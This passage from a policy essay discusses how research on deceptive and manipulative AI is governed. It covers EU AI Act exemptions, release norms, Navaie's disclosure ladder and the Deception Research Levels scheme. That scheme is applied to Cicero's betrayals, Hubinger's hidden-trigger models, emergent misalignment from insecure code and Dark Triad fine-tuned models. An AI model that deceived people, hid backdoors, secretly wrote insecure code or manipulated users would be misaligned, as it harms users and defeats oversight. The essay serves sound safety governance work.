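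The Zurich experiment on Reddit could have raised this question in its last weeks, after the ban took effect. The Act applies to operators outside the EU if someone uses their system's output there. But even without an exemption, a regulator would have had to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely, and the university had judged the risks minimal. Research ethics rules on consent are much stricter about such experiments than this ban is.

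Releasing a system can also end the exemption. The Act applies once someone places a system on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission counts direct downloads and online access as supply. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that this could cover researchers who upload code and models to sites like GitHub and Hugging Face. They read the scientific exemption as covering only putting a system into service. They add that uploading might not count as research at all, because the investigation is complete without it, but they acknowledge the opposite view that publishing code and models is now an integral part of the science. An open-source licence doesn't protect a manipulative system, because the Act's open-source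 exemption excludes anything that falls under the bans.

Wernick and Meding may overstate the danger for universities. A free upload can still be commercial, but the definition requires a commercial activity, and sharing a model alongside a paper is not obviously one. The ban also covers AI systems rather than bare models. They say a model becomes a system when someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface. An online demo of a manipulative chatbot therefore carries more legal risk than a file containing its weights. But misuse of the file is harder to prevent, since researchers can't withdraw it the way they can switch off a demo.

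According to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, people affected by the Act have asked for clearer guidance on how its research exemptions work in practice. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

### Norms for publishing

The best-known precedent for holding back a language model is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It looked for misuse between releases and reported no strong evidence of any. That result doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. The policy didn't bind anyone else, and two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the full model in August.

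Researchers could release models with a built-in vice in stages, starting with one too weak to do much harm. But Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, so the safest models might be of little use to other researchers.

The Partnership on AI, an organisation whose members include companies, universities and charities, has tried to make such decisions common practice. It suggests that researchers decide separately how to release each part of a project (the findings, data, model, code and online access). They can delay a part until defences exist, fix a release date in advance, or wait for an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result. They can also share a part only with people they trust. A team that waits can protect its claim to the discovery by publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code it can later use to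 prove the paper already existed.

The Partnership on AI accepts that these measures mostly buy time, and it lists ways they can fail if only some researchers adopt them. A conference might reject a paper because its authors withheld dangerous data. A company might call its secrecy responsible when it only wants to protect a product. Computer security's practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it is also hard to copy, because someone who discovers how to make convincing fake video has no obvious person to warn.

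Conferences have more power over researchers, who need them to accept their papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, requires authors to state on a checklist whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as usage terms or restricted access. Authors can answer "no" or "not applicable", and the organisers don't reject a paper for that answer alone. Wernick and Meding point out that NeurIPS also encourages authors to publish their models and code. Researchers may think about a release because of the checklist, but they still decide what to do.

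Companies' terms of use can be more binding than any of these norms. Because of OpenAI's policies, Lulla and colleagues dropped some psychopathy statements when training OpenAI's models, but they still ran the experiment and kept those statements for the other models.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more detailed procedure. It includes a ladder with four levels of disclosure:

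| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, evaluation tools and results |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, weights or attack details, and with the reason on record |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who accept terms |
| L3: delayed release | A notice of what they are withholding and why, with the material to follow once the risk has fallen |

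The ladder separates the evidence for a claim from the capability behind it. Navaie notes that drug companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how to make the drug. A team could similarly publish every test it ran on a manipulative chatbot without releasing the chatbot.

The lead researcher could withhold something only if an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert agreed. The three would sign a statement of who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, what could reduce it, which level applies, and when they will reconsider. A public log would record the decision, and anyone could challenge it before a new committee.

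This procedure prevents researchers from using safety as an excuse to hide weak work. But it applies only when they want to withhold something. A team that publishes everything never has to convene the committee, so the procedure would not have stopped Yannic Kilcher from posting GPT-4chan's weights. For models with a built-in vice, a committee should also review the decision to release. No authority requires researchers to follow the ladder.

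### The Deception Research Levels

In April 2026, Starace and colleagues proposed a scheme for research on deceptive AI. They modelled it on biosafety levels, which set a laboratory's precautions according to what a germ can do, regardless of what the scientists intend to do with it.

A project falls under the scheme if its system deceives in the sense that Ward and colleagues defined. An evaluator then gives it a score from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, imagining that someone misuses the work:

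| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles compromised | None, or minimally | One or two, partly | Several | All five |
| Severity of harm | Inconvenience | Moderate, recoverable | Significant, possibly lasting | Critical or cascading |
| Reversibility | Immediate | Takes effort | Difficult | Impossible |
| Scale | One person | Up to a small group | A community or platform | Society |
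| Vulnerability of those affected | General public, not targeted | General public, in a bounded setting | May include vulnerable people | Targets vulnerable people |

The five ethical principles come from the AI4People framework. They are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's right to decide for themselves, fairness, and "explicability", which requires that people can understand a system and that someone is accountable for it.

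The highest of the five scores decides the project's level. A project with four 1s and a 3 is at level 3. Each level keeps the safeguards of those below it and adds its own:

- **Level 1** requires ethics approval, consent where people take part, and documentation of how the deception works. Participants learn the truth as part of the design.
- **Level 2** requires a separate code store that logs who opens it. Publications describe the method only in general terms and discuss its possible misuse.
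- **Level 3** requires researchers to develop ways of detecting and countering the deception alongside the deception itself, and to publish those defences with it. A named person is responsible for compliance, outsiders review the work before publication, and the team must be able to stop the experiment and delete the weights.
- **Level 4** restricts the full method to vetted staff. The researchers notify the government, pay for an outside security audit, remove critical details from publications and watch for misuse afterwards.

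Starace and colleagues tried the scheme on eight published projects, including these five:

| Project | Principles | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solly, the Liar's Poker agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cicero | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergent misalignment from insecure code | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hubinger's models with a hidden trigger | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
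| Dogra's amendments with hidden beneficiaries | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Cicero scored 2 for ethical principles because its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI or when its plans had turned hostile. This partly compromised their ability to make their own decisions and to understand the system. The harm ended with each game, but the method of choosing messages that hide a plan could transfer to other settings.

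The emergent misalignment experiment reached level 3 on only one score. Starace and colleagues judged that it violated three principles, since a model that secretly writes insecure code benefits nobody, harms its users and behaves unpredictably even for its developers. The other scores were lower because programmers know how to find and patch such security holes, and each user would have to run the code before it could do harm. Surprisingly, the rating is based on the insecure code, not the broad malice that made the study famous. The malicious answers were often incoherent or out of place, while the insecure code looked like ordinary help from an assistant.

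### Scoring the Dark Triad models

The scores below are a new application of Starace and colleagues' scheme to the models that Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned on antisocial questionnaire answers. Neither team has endorsed these scores.

It isn't certain that the models qualify at all. The scheme covers only systems that deceive someone, and a model trained to be callous or vain need not deceive anyone. The model trained on Machiavellian answers has the best claim, because its training set included approval of lying and of telling people what they want to hear. But in the message game it only picked an option, and nobody has shown that it led a person to believe something false. If an evaluator lets that model in on the grounds that its training was meant to produce a manipulator, these scores seem reasonable:

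- **Ethical principles: 3.** The training made the model readier to endorse harm and to approve of manipulating people. It also changed answers on subjects the training set hardly mentioned, so its developers can't fully predict what it will do.
- **Severity: 2.** A callous adviser could cost someone money or a friendship. The evidence that the model would do worse is weak, because the tests measured answers to questionnaires and dilemmas rather than conduct.
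- **Reversibility: 2.** People can recover from most bad advice, though not immediately.
- **Scale: 2.** The model would talk to one person at a time, but a website could offer it to a group.
- **Vulnerability: 2.** The training didn't target anyone in particular. A company that used the model as a companion for lonely people would raise this to 3 or 4.

The highest score barely puts the model at level 3. An evaluator who thought two principles were partly compromised, instead of three fully compromised, would put it at level 2. This matters because only level 3 would require Lulla and colleagues to supply a detector.

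A personality questionnaire could help detect the trait, since the dark models scored high on one, but it would be easy to fool. Popa and colleagues drastically changed most models' scores by altering the test's stated purpose. An internal signal like the "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found might work better. The "light" training set is a possible remedy, but it lowered the scores of ordinary models, which doesn't show that it would repair a dark one. Requiring a test and a possible remedy would have made the study more useful, because other researchers could have learned whether the trait is detectable inside the model, as well as how the model describes itself.

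### Weak points of the scheme

Starace and colleagues designed the scheme and did all the scoring themselves. They worked separately and then compared results, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how often outsiders would agree with them. In borderline cases, both scorers had relied on a criterion that wasn't in the scheme, which one called "transferability" and the other "probability of real-world harm". They later added it as a tiebreaker, based on whether the deception works on real material, such as bills before Congress, or only in an artificial game.

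Their rating of their own research shows how much room for judgement remains. Two of them had built the game character that misleads other agents, and the team gave it a 2 on every dimension, one level below the duty to build a detector. Yet they wrote in their notes on the scores that the method "transfers directly to any persuasion context" and has no demonstrated defence. Their description of level 3 covers methods that are directly transferable and scalable. They chose level 2 because the program itself would need substantial re-engineering to work outside the game. But they had rated Dogra's work on legislation by what the published method enables, regardless of what happened to the program. An outside evaluator might well have put the game character at level 3.

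The rule that the highest score decides has a reason behind it. The scores for emergent misalignment average exactly 2, which would hide the one serious problem. But the rule also turns small errors into high levels. Suppose a project deserves a 2 on every dimension, and an evaluator has a 10% chance of scoring each one too high. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

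so the project has a 41% chance of landing at level 3 or above by mistake. An error in the other direction changes nothing, because the remaining 2s still decide the level. Starace and colleagues accept some over-classification as the price of caution. A large company could absorb the extra reviews easily, but a doctoral student might drop the project.

The scheme ignores researchers' intentions, on the grounds that nobody can verify them and that people who copy a published method won't necessarily use it for its original purpose. This argument is good for publication but weaker for work that stays in a laboratory, where a team may plant a fault in a model to test a detector and delete the model the same week. The scheme gives the whole project one level, although running an experiment and releasing its products carry different risks. It also measures only possible harm, so a project that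 would greatly help defenders gets the same level as an equally dangerous one that would help nobody.

Purpose still affects the scoring. In justifying the 3 for emergent misalignment, Starace and colleagues write that the mechanism has "no counterbalancing beneficial purpose". But the researchers who studied emergent misalignment wanted to find out what narrow training does to a model, and several teams have since used their data to look for remedies.

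A larger gap is that the scheme covers only deception. It doesn't cover persuasion as long as the system acts as though its claims are true. A team could train a model to be as persuasive as possible, test it on thousands of people with true arguments, and never need to score it. The scheme also leaves out hatred and favouritism. It would cover GPT-4chan because it posed as human, but someone who trained the same model and published it without running any bots might not have to score it.

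The scheme can also miss unplanned deception. Starace and colleagues admit that it would not have flagged Cicero at the design stage, because Meta was aiming for honesty. They call Cicero's final classification unambiguous, but the definition requires intent, and Cicero may not have intended to cause its opponents' decisions.

Nobody enforces the scheme. Starace and colleagues hope that ethics committees will use it, that conferences will ask authors to classify their own papers, and that funders will demand more of projects at level 3 and above. Self-classification would probably work much like the NeurIPS checklist, except that authors would be tempted to rate their work no higher than level 2. Even willing institutions would find it hard to enforce the duty to build a detector, because only level 4 sets a minimum standard for it. A team at level 3 could meet the duty with a detector that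 catches very little. Starace and colleagues concede that for deception that resists safety training, they are asking researchers to solve a problem the field doesn't yet know how to solve.

### What researchers have released

Without a common rule, researchers who built similar things have released them very differently:

| Project | Open to anyone | Restricted or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Small version at once, full model after nine months | Full model until then |
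| Cicero | Code and trained models | Players' messages, available on application |
| GPT-4chan | Weights, until Hugging Face blocked them | Code for the bots; logs on request |
| Yotsuba, the later remake of GPT-4chan | Test results | Model, for vetted researchers |
| Insecure-code experiments | Training data | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, which runs only on OpenAI's servers |
| Zurich experiment on Reddit | Draft paper, later withdrawn | Data |

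The reasons for these choices also varied. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it worried that others might misuse it, while the Grover team said that same year that it planned to release its model to help people detect fake news. Meta considered Diplomacy a safe setting for research, and Kilcher challenged his critics to name a harm. The Zurich team withdrew its paper after a public outcry that was more about how the team had treated people than about how others might misuse the findings.

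GPT-4chan and Yotsuba learned from the same posts and write the same kind of abuse, so risk can't explain why one was free to download and the other isn't. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the same problem among companies, where one may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

When a company hosts a model, that can automatically limit what leaks. Researchers who fine-tune GPT-4o, for example, never receive its weights, so they can't leak them. However, anyone with the training data can pay to repeat the fine-tuning for as long as OpenAI allows it, and if a model's weights are freely available, nobody can stop them. When the training set is as small as the 36 answers that produced a Machiavellian model, publishing the data is nearly the same as releasing the fine-tuned model.

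Prompts are usually the easiest part of a study to justify releasing. Withholding one as simple as Berg and Lulla's would protect very little. Other researchers also need the exact wording to check a result, because rewording a prompt can change a model's response from refusal to full cooperation.

### Openness, replication and restricted access

The best argument for openness is that it makes replication possible, because much of this research has turned out to be fragile. Nief and colleagues could show that the transfer of preferences through numbers depends on a particular kind of fine-tuning only because they could repeat the experiment. Such checks are still rare. Navaie examined ten papers on making AI safe and found none that cited an independent test of its main claim. With so few papers and one person judging them, the true share that cite such a test could be as high as 28%, but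 even that would be low for a field in which a wrong result can make people trust an unsafe system. The Partnership on AI adds that openness about dangerous research lets others work on remedies and the public discuss the risks.

To check a result, researchers often need the full record of the runs more than they need the model. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents. None reported, alongside the main score, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. Suppose a team runs 100 games, 20 crash, and the agent lies in 24 of the remaining 80. Its rate of lying is 30% if the team leaves out the crashes and 24% if it counts them as honest games. The paper found that changing only rules like these, while keeping the models' outputs the same, could move a score by as much as 20.9 percentage points and reverse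 the ranking of two models.

They also found things in published records that the original researchers had not reported. In one set of safety tests, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe involved forbidden tool use. Research on built-in vices would also benefit from published records. A full record that included Cicero's plans, for instance, would have settled much of the dispute over whether its betrayals were premeditated.

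The case for restricting access is strongest for model weights. Özcan and colleagues stress that a developer can't take back a published model and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by further fine-tuning. Licences are a poor defence, since people have reportedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes that the licence forbade. Özcan and colleagues therefore want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A model with a built-in vice may have no safeguards left to remove. But they are writing about the most capable models, and a small model that imitates a paranoid patient hardly needs the same scrutiny.

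Restricting access also creates problems. The Partnership on AI points out that anyone can claim to be a researcher, that checking this takes time and money, and that the people who check may be accused of gatekeeping. A researcher at a small university may find it harder to get approval than one at a famous laboratory. If the model's makers choose who may test it, they may favour people unlikely to embarrass them, which is why Navaie wants outsiders to be able to challenge a refusal.

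These are arguments for publishing records and test results by default and controlling access to the weights of strongly manipulative models, but records can be dangerous too. Someone could use a log of several thousand conversations in which a chatbot manipulated people, published as research evidence, to train another manipulative chatbot. Masters and colleagues therefore let researchers redact a record or restrict access to it, as long as they declare what is missing and why.

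An outside team can check a system thoroughly even when researchers have to apply for the data. Meta made them apply for the players' messages from Cicero's games, but Wongkamjan and colleagues still measured how often Cicero failed to do what it had promised.
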